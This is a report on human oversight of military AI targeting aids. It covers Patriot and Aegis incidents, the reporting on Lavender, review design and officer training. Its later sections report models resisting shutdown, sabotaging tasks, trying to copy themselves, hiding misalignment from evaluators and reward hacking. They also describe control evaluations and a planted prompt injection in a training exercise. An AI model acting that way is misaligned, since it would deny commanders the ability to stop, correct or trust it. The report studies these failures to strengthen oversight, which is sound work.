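The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and friendly aircraft fly. The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but the system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made people more willing to use it. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

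The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's display showed a missile coming straight towards the battery's crew. The software's criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them.

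The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The crew had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired at the Tornado, killing both airmen.

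The crew had followed the rules of engagement and had the authority to hold fire. But they had little time, and the equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had included little on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

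Commanders then tried to add a check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference later caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at battalion level, who only wanted to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, the second aircraft, instead. Some other accounts describe the F/A-18 as another misclassification.

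The extra check failed because it governed the state of the launchers but should have governed the decision to fire at a particular track. As a result, an order that sounded like preparation removed the last barrier to firing. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

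After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistake less likely, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. The Army later changed the chain of command for engagements and taught crews to query the system's classifications. These measures don't remove the underlying difficulty, which the general in charge of air defence described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant through the boredom.

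### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis ship-defense system can do much the same things as the Army's Patriot, including firing without human input. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that the two services used these similar systems in very different ways. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. If time was short and the contact gave no correct reply, crews had to assume it was an enemy.

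The Navy's approach has failed too. In July 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew did not seem to recognise this information and reported a descending military one. That would be a misreading, whereas Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later treated the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected correct output. A clearer display might help prevent misreading but would do little about distrust.

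The comparison between Patriot and Aegis shows that the amount of human judgement in a system depends on doctrine, staffing and training as well as software, so a force can change it without buying anything new. These cases can't establish which service's practice is safer. Friendly aircraft accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but there is no comparable figure for Aegis. Ships also have larger crews and face different threats.

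### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of rushed approvals comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender, the system that scores individuals, had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers had permission to treat its output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that about 10 per cent were wrong.

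If this account is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of mistake. It would reveal that a woman was now using a militant's phone, but not that the system had wrongly marked a male aid worker, or a man who shared a militant's name, as a fighter. One officer also described constant pressure to produce more targets, which would have discouraged reviewers from rejecting recommendations.

The reporting on the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, is mostly about how many targets it produces. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said it had produced 100 targets in a day, whereas the military used to produce about 50 a year in Gaza. The 20-second figure comes from the reporting on Lavender and is not evidence of how long officers spent on the Gospel's recommendations.

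The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack. It said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. It has also said that the Gospel only makes recommendations, which a person must match with their own identification.

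Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. That would shift responsibility from hurried officers to the commanders who set the threshold, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked a name, because officers could easily have made short checks under a low threshold.

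Both accounts could be partly true, since the military described its procedure and the officers described what they did. There appear to be no public logs of how long reviewers spent, what evidence they opened or how often they refused. The 10 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the army chose its sample and what it counted as a militant. An independent investigator with access to time stamps and target files could probably answer most of these questions.

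### Six ways to strengthen the check

Each of the following options addresses a different weakness, and a force will probably need several of them.

| Option | Weakness it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second source | Errors in the data that the aid used | Sensors, analysts and delay |
| Evidence against the recommendation shown first | Approval on a first impression | Refusal of some good recommendations |
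| Judgement recorded before the aid's answer appears | Copying the aid | Up to twice the work on each case |
| Tiered review | Equal time for trivial and grave cases | Errors that end up in the light tier |
| Random audits | A decline in care that nobody notices | Skilled staff, while most errors still get through |
| Cap on volume | Checks that shrink as the queue grows | Valid targets wait or escape |

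A second source has to actually be independent of the first. If a phone signal places a man in a house and the force then sends a drone there, the drone's footage may show a man but won't confirm who he is. The reviewer should be able to trace both sources to their origins, because two intelligence reports may rely on the same intercepted call.

Separate software or a second analyst would be a better choice for finding the contrary evidence that reviewers see first than the aid that made the recommendation, which may have discarded that evidence or never recognised it. If the contrary evidence is usually trivial ("image quality moderate"), reviewers will learn to skip it, so the display should be able to show plainly that a search found nothing.

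Recording a judgement first works only if the reviewer doesn't already know the aid's answer. If she sees only objects the aid has flagged, she knows its answer from the start. Designers can mix in objects the aid did not flag and hide its labels until she has answered. This adds to her workload but also tests for omissions. Horowitz and Kahn had participants answer first in every round, so their experiment can't show whether this reduced automation bias. It does suggest a possible drawback, since people may cling to an answer once they have given it.

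Tiered review saves the most time. Suppose the 1,000 nominations are 700 vehicles that two sensors have seen in open country, 250 buildings and 50 people. If reviewers spend one minute on each vehicle, ten on each building and 45 on each person, they need about 91 hours, a little over half the time they would need to spend ten minutes on every case. The force can sort cases by the criteria it used to divide decisions between people and machines, but it should leave out the aid's own confidence, because otherwise the aid's most confident mistakes will get the lightest check.

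An audit repeats the check on a random sample of approvals, with more time and better evidence. In the 20-second example, reviewers approve 970 nominations (assuming they refuse no good ones), and 70 of those are wrong. An auditor who examines 50 approvals for 45 minutes each needs 37.5 hours and will find three or four errors on average. The chance of finding none is about 2 per cent. The commander would learn by the next day that the fast review isn't working. The audit prevents harm directly only if it takes place before the strike.

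Capping the number of nominations reviewed is the simplest way to protect the time each check needs, but it gives more influence to whatever selects them. If reviewers can see only 360 of 1,000 ranked candidates, some of those 360 should therefore be drawn at random from further down the list.

There is little evidence on how well these measures work in targeting. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research finding that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. That gives general support to a second source and an early judgement, but nobody seems to have published a trial comparing all six measures on military recommendations. A headquarters could run a small trial itself, using archived cases and a few planted errors.

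### Choices about the screen and the staff

The most important setting is what the system does if the reviewer does nothing. Patriot's automatic mode fired unless the operator intervened, which may be unavoidable against a missile that will land in a minute. A planned strike should go ahead only if the reviewer approves it. The button should also name its effect, because "Fire at track 14" is harder to misunderstand than "ready".

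Designers have to decide when the software may overrule the person. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Airbus, whose flight software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing, whose software warns them but lets them go ahead. Both approaches have good safety records when a manufacturer applies them consistently and pilots know which one their aircraft uses. A decision aid could enforce the no-strike list with a hard limit that only a named senior officer can lift, and use warnings for everything else. Too many warnings make it harder to identify the problem. In 2009 the crew of Air France Flight 447 received so many alerts at once that they struggled to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

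Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A fluent paragraph of reasons from a language model may have this effect. It is probably better to show the reviewer the original images and reports, with their times and sources, and to clearly mark anything the aid inferred.

If two reviewers each independently catch 30 per cent of errors in a 20-second check, together they catch 51 per cent, and the second check adds only 5.6 hours. In practice the gain is smaller because both tend to miss the same difficult cases. It shrinks further if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved, so they should answer separately. They should also report to someone who isn't judged by the number of strikes, and they need other work between sessions, since few people can stay alert to rare errors for a whole shift.

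Many of these choices are expensive to change later. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for a certification process that would let the military and Congress review design choices before the Pentagon awards a contract. An official can do something similar without a new law by making the supplier demonstrate the screen, with real reviewers and the planned daily volume of recommendations, before signing a contract.

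### The reply that people also make mistakes

Defenders of decision aids point out that targeting without them goes wrong too. The Vincennes crew shot down an airliner even though the ship's computer gave them correct information. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that more human control can be more dangerous. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

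A decision aid doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the realistic alternative. But the aircraft carrier catapult is a poor model for targeting, because the Navy has watched many launches under similar conditions and knows within seconds whether each one worked. A force that strikes the wrong person may never find out, so it can't build up the same evidence that the machine is safe to run without human intervention.

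The comparison also depends on whether one counts the error rate or the number of errors. In another invented example, a force without an aid approves 100 targets a day, of which 15 are wrong. With the aid and the 20-second review, it approves 970 a day, of which 70 are wrong. The error rate falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, but the number of wrong strikes more than quadruples. If the force used the aid but kept to 100 targets a day, it would make about seven wrong strikes a day with the 20-second review and about two with the ten-minute review.

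The additional valid targets might shorten the war and save lives overall, but accuracy figures for the aid can't establish this, because it depends on the whole campaign. A commander who justifies an aid by its lower error rate should be ready to show how the number of strikes has changed.

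## Training users, and how the material compares with alignment research

The people who check a decision aid's recommendations need to know how it tends to fail. Armed forces have begun to teach this, but most of the training material they publish is about chatbots for office work. Training for targeting platforms such as the Maven Smart System appears largely closed to outsiders, so it is hard to tell whether operators ever practise refusing a bad recommendation.

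The published material varies in authority. Doctrine sets out how a force's leaders expect it to operate, and courses teach some of it. Articles in service journals are non-binding opinion, often written by serving officers or instructors.

### Doctrine and general courses in the United States

Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, from 2025, is for airmen of all ranks. Eglin Air Force Base's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* describes it as a bridge between existing policy and new operational needs. The note covers uses of AI from air superiority to logistics and command and control, and lists biased data, cybersecurity and the need for people fluent in AI among the challenges. An appendix helps airmen assess whether and how to use an AI tool in their own work. It's a good sign that the appendix starts with whether to use the tool, since many courses assume it will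 be used. But an airman assessing a targeting aid will seldom know what its developers rewarded in training, so someone else has to get that information from the supplier.

Most American service members first encounter generative AI through GenAI.mil, which gives them commercial models on a secure network. At its launch in December 2025, the War Department announced free training for all employees, meant to "build confidence in using AI". It also told them that a link to Google Search would make the output reliable and dramatically reduce hallucinations (invented facts presented as true). DefenseScoop's sources said the Pentagon had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training, apart from a ban on uploading personal data. The two accounts could both be right if the department announced the sessions before it had written the guides. Telling new users that the output is reliable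 is a poor way to teach them to check it, because even when a search supplies a recent document, the model may still misstate its contents.

Every Marine must complete a basic AI course by 31 December 2026, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026). In the 45-minute online course, experts discuss key concepts, practical uses and responsible use in interview-style segments. A spokesman said it promotes awareness rather than technical expertise. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates basic AI training course for all troops* (2026) adds that the material covers how AI can support decisions and links to GenAI.mil. Marines have to log in to take the course, so the lessons are not public. The Marine Corps was also developing intermediate and advanced courses.

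Other parts of the force leave more to local commanders. National Guard officials know what kind of AI literacy they want, but NGAUS's *Smarter Tools Smarter Force* reports that each state does its own training. Two Guard units could therefore arrive at the same headquarters with quite different preparation.

Much of this training aims to get people to use the tools. MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* quotes the Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, who said in July that training was "driving the adoption". By then 1.5 million people had used GenAI.mil, and the department had created more than 100,000 agents for specific tasks. An industry adviser said at the same event that these agents mostly do paperwork and don't make operational decisions. Adoption is a reasonable goal for paperwork tools, but it is the wrong measure of a course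 on a targeting aid, because an officer can fully adopt the aid by approving everything it suggests.

The teaching texts for Marines are more practical than the announcements. Semper Admin Portal's *Practical AI Use for Marines* pairs each limitation with a way to handle it. For hallucination, it gives the example of a chatbot that cites "MARADMIN 999/27", an administrative message that doesn't exist, and tells readers to verify every citation and fact. It advises them to cross-check sensitive output for bias and to look up recent policies that the training data may lack, and warns that a model may misunderstand the context. *AI Fluency*, a public course text for Marines on a personal website, teaches people to manage the tool as they would staff, by breaking work into pieces, knowing what good work looks like and checking quality.

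This advice is sensible for someone drafting a letter but less useful to an analyst with a list of nine vehicles, who can confirm all nine without learning that the database held a tenth. The comparison with managing staff is also limited, because a sergeant learns over several months which mistakes a particular corporal makes, whereas a model's mistakes can change overnight with a new version.

### Staff colleges, journals and a course in Hungary

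Officers at staff college get more on bias and judgement. The Army's data literacy guide for commanders and staff names seven biases: selection, historical, measurement, cognitive, reporting, algorithmic and automation. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff School, discuss the guide in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They give the example of an AI trained on rural terrain that a unit uses in a city without retraining it. They come close to describing misalignment when they warn that an AI in an autonomous weapon could act against the commander's intent because of "unintended conclusions in its logic". But they list this with coding errors and hail damage as a malfunction that a person can stop.

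They worry most about the effect on the officer. Following Aristotle, they hold that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, so a commander who keeps deferring to an aid will gradually lose the ability to judge for herself, even if the aid is accurate. They call this moral deskilling and want training with AI to include training against overreliance. The argument is plausible, but it is philosophical, and they don't measure whether officers who use decision aids judge worse.

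There are some signs of deference to AI in the classroom. In *Change or Just Cheating?*, Devine and Graham (2026), an Army instructor and a recent graduate, report that officers increasingly hand in essays written by AI despite restrictions. They cite another instructor, Matt Woessner, who noticed that students question their classmates but accept what the AI tells them. Devine and Graham acknowledge that the evidence is limited because cheating with AI is hard to prove.

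Instructors disagree about the remedy. James Lacey would use AI throughout the course, while Woessner prefers a middle way, with more oral exams and other tests that exclude AI. Devine and Graham want officers to practise both with and without AI, because an enemy may jam the network just when a unit needs its tools. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, likewise tells US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. He thinks training has fallen behind the technology and wants to give users "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Practising with and without the tool seems right for decision aids too.

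*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), written by an Italian Army major and published in a Marine Corps University Press journal, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action. Gallitelli warns about opaque models and about overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. He also revisits the body counts used in Vietnam. A later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered them an effective measure. He concludes that numbers can't capture war and that people must keep the final judgement. An alignment researcher would add that a flawed measure becomes more dangerous when software optimises it, because the software will find ways to raise the number that would not have occurred to any staff officer.

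Officer cadets at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service take a semester-long ethics course built around a language-model simulation called Major Plato. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes how cadets make decisions in a developing crisis with advice from simulated subordinates, whose advice sometimes only seems helpful. Many cadets worked out what the system appeared to reward. They used stock terms such as "proportionality" where they didn't fit, repeated the instructions as their reasons, and chose safe options that made little operational sense. The article compares this to Goodhart's law. The cadets gamed the exercise much as a model can exploit its reward function, so the course could be a vivid way to teach the idea.

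The British defence laboratory Dstl has published short introductions to AI, called Biscuit Books, including one on how to assure AI systems. JSP 936 adds a general duty by making "understanding" one of its five principles, but that principle doesn't specify what instructors should teach.

### Where the two fields study the same problem

Even the word "alignment" can cause confusion in a classroom. CNAS points out that the Pentagon's AI lexicon defines it as a measure of how far a model's behaviour represents human preferences or values. A commander is more likely to ask whether the aid pursues the objective she gave it, and an aid could reflect most people's values and still rank targets badly for her operation. Several other ideas appear in both fields under different names.

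| Military teaching | Alignment research | Shared problem | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Specifying an objective | Getting someone else to serve a purpose and not just the wording | A subordinate can ask what an order means, while training gives a model only a score |
| Calibrated trust | Overseeing systems that outperform their overseers | Deciding when to rely on an answer | Calibration requires finding out whether past answers were right |
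| Operational testing | Model evaluation | Predicting behaviour in real use | A model may recognise the test |
| Command authority | Acceptance of correction | Stopping or redirecting an action | A soldier has a legal duty to obey, and a model does not |
| Insider threat | Misaligned models | Harm from inside the organisation | Copies of one model can work in a hundred offices |

**Intent and specification.** A subordinate usually explains a plan back to the commander before carrying it out, so she can correct misunderstandings. This doesn't work well with a language model, which can restate her intent perfectly and still rank targets by a different criterion. She would learn more by comparing its choices with her own. Suppose she picks 20 pairs of targets, in which one target is easy to confirm and the other matters more to the operation, and writes down which she would strike first. An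 aid that chose at random would agree with her on 15 or more pairs only about 2 per cent of the time. If she favoured the more important targets, an aid that had learned to prefer easy ones would disagree with her on nearly all the pairs.

**Trust and oversight.** Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance deserves. Learning to do this takes feedback, such as a weather forecaster gets the next day, but an officer may never find out whether a suspected fighter really was one. Alignment researchers study a harder version of this problem, called scalable oversight, where the overseer can't judge the answer even with time to examine it. They try dividing a task into parts that a person can check, or using one model to find flaws in another's work.

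According to CNAS, a second model is a reliable check only if it is about as capable as the first and independent of it. In a hypothetical example, a decision aid makes 100 errors, and the checking model catches 80 per cent of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all 100, it misses 20. If both models learned from similar data and, as a result, neither can recognise half the errors, the checking model catches only 40 and misses 60. An officer who sees two systems agree therefore needs to know who built them and what they were trained on.

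**Operational testing and evaluation.** Military testers and alignment researchers both want tests that resemble real use. Operational testers are good at keeping the enemy's plan from the troops, but they have less practice at keeping equipment from detecting that it is being tested, which mattered little until models began to recognise tests. CNAS recommends testing models in realistic copies of national security systems, similar to the ranges that forces already use for cyber exercises. It also notes that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely.

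Military teaching assumes that a commander can stop what her subordinates are doing. CNAS reports that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had a pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. A stop function should therefore work without the model's cooperation, and the technical staff should be able to cut off the model's access from outside.

A model should not obey everyone and should accept correction only from the people with authority over it. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a perfectly obedient aid would follow them. It would also follow an intruder who had stolen an officer's password.

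**Insiders.** Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the closest connection between the two fields in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They work at the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The official US definition of an insider threat requires someone with authorised access who harms national security "wittingly or unwittingly", so the argument doesn't depend on whether a model has intentions. Models now have authorised access to classified networks, and in experiments they have sabotaged tasks, disclosed information without permission and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. But most insider-threat rules leave models out because they define an insider as a person.

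They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will be used, monitoring it continuously so that staff can block harmful actions, and adding limits that hold even if testing and monitoring fail. They also want agencies to state in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access, as agencies do for people with clearances.

The gap in the definitions looks real and would be easy to close. But Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call models "functionally indistinguishable" from human personnel. A model has no debts or foreign relatives to investigate, but testers can test it with the same temptation 1,000 times, which they can't do with a clerk. Every copy of a model is also likely to share its faults, whereas a disloyal clerk's colleagues may well be loyal. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in experiments doesn't mean a model will behave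 that way in service.

### What the training material leaves out

The training texts mostly treat a bad output as a mistake or a bias. None of the Army's seven biases describes a system that has learned the wrong objective, and every fault for which the Marines' chatbot guide gives a remedy is a form of unreliability. The published description of the 45-minute course is too general to show whether the course covers misalignment. CSET gives the best public advice on training operators, but its summary of that advice doesn't mention misalignment either.

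Reward hacking is the easiest omission to fix because officers have already seen people do it. Anyone who has seen a unit prepare for an inspection understands how a score can improve while readiness does not. An instructor only needs to add that training can also teach software to score better without doing its job better, and then ask what this aid was rewarded for.

Concealed misalignment is harder to teach. A model may behave well because it has learned when misbehaviour gets noticed. In that case, a long record of good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of how it behaves unobserved. CNAS describes Anthropic research in which safety training produced models that seemed aligned on prompts resembling that training but remained misaligned on other tasks. An officer who has used a decision aid for six months on tasks involving vehicles shouldn't assume that it deserves the same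 trust on tasks involving people.

Evaluation awareness matters most to whoever certifies a unit. CSET sensibly recommends that units renew their certification regularly, but a model could learn to recognise a regular inspection that uses standard cases.

Officers also need to know that a model's stated reasoning proves little. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve this reasoning and to consider requiring suppliers to make it faithful and readable. But nobody can yet guarantee that it is faithful, so an operator should check the facts it cites and disregard how convincing it sounds.

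It would be unfair to expect 45 minutes of training for every clerk and driver to cover all of this. The omissions matter when an officer moves from GenAI.mil to a targeting aid without further training.

### What alignment research leaves out

In alignment experiments, the developer and the user usually both want the model to do the task. War adds an enemy who studies the system's weaknesses. If he learns that an aid favours vehicles with clear pictures, he can park old trucks in the open and keep his launchers under netting. The aid then does what its training rewarded, and he benefits without touching its software. CNAS and the IAPS memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways both discuss hostile interference, but mostly as a separate problem from misalignment. An instructor should teach them together, because an enemy can exploit a misaligned aid more easily than he can hack a sound one.

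Alignment research also largely leaves out legal responsibility. When a model sabotages a task in an experiment, the researchers record it and move on, but after an unlawful strike an investigator has to establish who decided and what they knew. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* discusses the danger that a person with little real control becomes the scapegoat for a complicated system. Training can add to that danger, because an operator who has been certified as understanding the aid's limits is easier to blame for an error that nobody in her position could have found.

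In alignment research, the human overseer is often rested and has no superior present. A captain at the end of a 12-hour shift may doubt a recommendation but not want to tell a colonel, particularly if the colonel has just praised the system to a general. Time pressure adds to this reluctance, because an objection that takes ten minutes to explain may hold up 20 other decisions. Oversight methods that work in a laboratory need testing under these conditions before a headquarters relies on them.

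### What the bridging documents recommend

The CNAS paper is about government capacity more than classroom training. It mainly argues that trust will soon limit the use of military AI more than capability does. As models improve, commanders will want to give them more data and authority, but can safely do so only with good evidence that the models pursue the right objective. CNAS therefore recommends that agencies hire alignment specialists, pay for outside evaluators and research, and find ways to verify how a developer trained a model. It also suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that a fault in one model doesn't affect every system.

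Its most useful idea for a training officer is the control evaluation. A red team plays a misaligned model, with the same access to email or code that the real model would have, and tries to cause harm without the staff noticing. This tests the staff and their procedures as well as the software, and nobody has to prove that the real model is misaligned.

The IAPS memo recommends that the Pentagon establish human accountability for decision aids, invest in making them reliable and secure, set standards for buying them, and train the people who use them. Under the first recommendation, a named individual would be accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting or recommendations for lethal force, and lawyers would review the aids as a "means or method of warfare". Operators would also carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, which could take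 a lot of time. If analysts can do 360 ten-minute reviews a day and each target needs a review at four stages, they can process only 90 targets a day. The memo would be stronger if it identified which stages matter most.

Its training recommendation rightly separates operators, commanders and technical staff, and would have all three groups learn the failure modes and how to mitigate them. It has no syllabus, but it also covers confirmation bias, the tendency to accept output that fits what one already believes, and operators' loss of skills they no longer use.

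American practitioners seem to agree that people are a bottleneck. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 current and former officials, officers and experts between April and July 2026. Respondents saw workforce literacy, data architecture and slow procurement as the main constraints on military AI, ahead of the technology. They ranked decisions accelerating beyond human command as the top military risk. When asked whether operators could detect and stop an agent that exceeded its limits and then restore safe behaviour, 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible. Several wrote that officials without technical skills have to rely on what vendors tell them.

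The survey is better evidence of what concerned insiders think than of what the whole profession thinks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, and 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, but the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. An estimate that uncertain is of little use to planners. The finding about literacy is more useful and depends less on anyone's view of the distant future.

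### Whether operators need the theory

A sceptical training officer could argue that operators should drill on known failures and leave misalignment to researchers. There is no public case of a targeting aid gaming its reward in combat, while hallucinations, outdated addresses and sensor errors are everyday problems. Operators can't inspect the aid's training anyway. Whatever caused a bad recommendation, they should check it against independent evidence and refuse it if the check fails. CSET's recommendations fit this view, since they concentrate on thorough training in a system's capabilities and limitations, examinations for people involved in lethal operations, and records of flaws and mistakes.

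The sceptic is mostly right about operators. They have little time, and a drill that ends in an action helps them more on a night shift than a definition does. The Patriot crews of 2003 had practised very little on false alarms, which is a reason to run more drills.

A list of known failures covers only what has already gone wrong, and it goes out of date with each new version of the model. More importantly, a drill on individual recommendations can't reveal when every recommendation on a list is accurate but the priorities are wrong. Operators who have passed that drill may even trust such a list more. They also need the habit of regularly checking what the aid left out, and one sentence of theory to explain why. Commanders need more theory because they set the aim and the tempo, and technical staff need most of it because only they can trace a pattern back to its cause.

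Nobody seems to have published a trial showing that a course on AI failures helps officers catch more bad recommendations. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice half as often as the public, but they also differed from the public in many other ways. Several Major Plato students mentioned the simulation when they later explained their decisions in field exercises, and instructors saw some of them reason more carefully over time. But there was no comparison group, and students may use a course's vocabulary without deciding any better.

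*AI Fluency* credits training for the results of a workplace trial in which people saved 25 minutes a day and more than 80 per cent didn't want to give up the tools. Those figures measure speed and satisfaction, but they don't show how many errors people caught or how colleagues would have done with the tools but no training. Devine and Graham also doubt that signing an AI policy pledge does much for honesty, which suggests that a signature at the end of a course won't make people more careful.

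A force could test its own course cheaply. Suppose untrained officers catch 40 per cent of planted errors and the force hopes training will raise this to 60 per cent. With one planted error per officer, it would need about 95 officers in each of two randomly assigned groups, one trained and one untrained, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The test should also include sound recommendations. Otherwise, a course that teaches officers to refuse everything would look like a success. Repeating the test after six months would show whether the effect lasts.

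### A short course for three groups

The following outline is for a force about to start using a targeting aid. The times are proposed, and a headquarters should adjust them after seeing how its own people perform.

| Group | Time | What they practise | How they qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 hours | Telling unreliability, tampering and misalignment apart; finding out what the aid's training rewarded; knowing who can stop it | Explain three real failures of this aid |
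| Operators | 1 day | Identifying targets unaided; finding independent evidence; sampling what the aid did not flag; refusing | Judge a mixed set of good and bad recommendations |
| Commanders | Half a day | Setting thresholds and daily volume; comparing the ranking with their own priorities; withdrawing the aid | Defend their settings to a lawyer and a sceptical analyst |
| Technical staff | 2 days | Comparing versions; tracing an output to the layer that caused it; reading stated reasoning with caution; playing a misaligned model | Find a fault that the instructor has planted |

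Operators should do the unaided work first. Commanders need the half day, though they may feel it is too long, because one badly chosen threshold can do more damage than an operator's careless approval. CSET also suggests that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer to spread new information and report incidents. That officer could run the course locally.

All three groups then do a three-hour exercise. Each team has four operators, a commander and a technician. The aid sends 24 recommendations an hour, which allows one operator to spend ten minutes on each. An instructor controls the aid's output.

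In the first hour, three of the 24 recommendations contain ordinary errors, such as naming a building whose occupants moved out last month. Operators should catch these by checking a second source.

In the second hour, the enemy interferes. A captured document contains a hidden instruction to the language model, and the aid starts to label one type of launcher as a bus. The operators may notice something odd, but the technician has to find the document, remove it from the aid's input and work out which earlier recommendations it affected.

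In the third hour, every recommendation is correct, but all of them are for parked trucks, although the commander has told the team that missile launchers are her priority. The aid has left 600 other objects unflagged, including 30 launchers. If an operator looks at a random sample of 50, the chance of finding at least one launcher is about 93 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a sample of 20. At a minute each, 50 objects take most of an hour, so the commander has to give up five reviews to make the check. Many teams will probably skip it because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

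If a team does find the launchers, the commander orders the aid to put them first. The instructor makes the next list show launchers at the top but trucks again further down, under another label. The team then has to decide whether to withdraw the aid, recall the lists already sent and finish the hour by hand.

The exercise should take place late in a shift, with an instructor playing a senior officer who calls to ask why the team is so slow. A junior operator who spots the problem then has to say so to someone who doesn't want to hear it. The instructors should record how long the objection takes to reach the commander and whether it changes anything.

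Trainees will expect a trick, much as a model may recognise an evaluation. Half the teams should therefore get a version in which the aid is sound in the third hour, because there are no launchers and the trucks really are the best targets available. A team that withdraws a sound aid without evidence should lose marks too. No team should learn which version it had until the debriefing.

During the debriefing, instructors should ask each person why they approved or refused particular recommendations, and compare the answers with the evidence that person opened. If instructors grade only the outcome, the next class will hear about the launchers and learn to ask for a sample by rote. The planted fault should change from class to class. When a new version of the model arrives, each team should repeat the exercise using errors that version makes.

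## Monitoring the system in use and investigating harm

Tests show how a decision aid performed on a particular date. Six months later, the enemy may have new vehicles, the data may be out of date, and the reviewers may have stopped opening the evidence. Someone has to notice these changes before a strike goes wrong, and if one does, investigators have to work out what part the aid played. Both tasks depend on records made while the aid was in use.

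### What to record for each recommendation

| Item | What to keep | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version number, thresholds and hidden instructions | Which other recommendations may share the fault |
| Inputs | A copy of the data the aid received | Whether the aid misread good data |
| Sources | Where each input came from, and when someone last verified it | Whether the data was already wrong |
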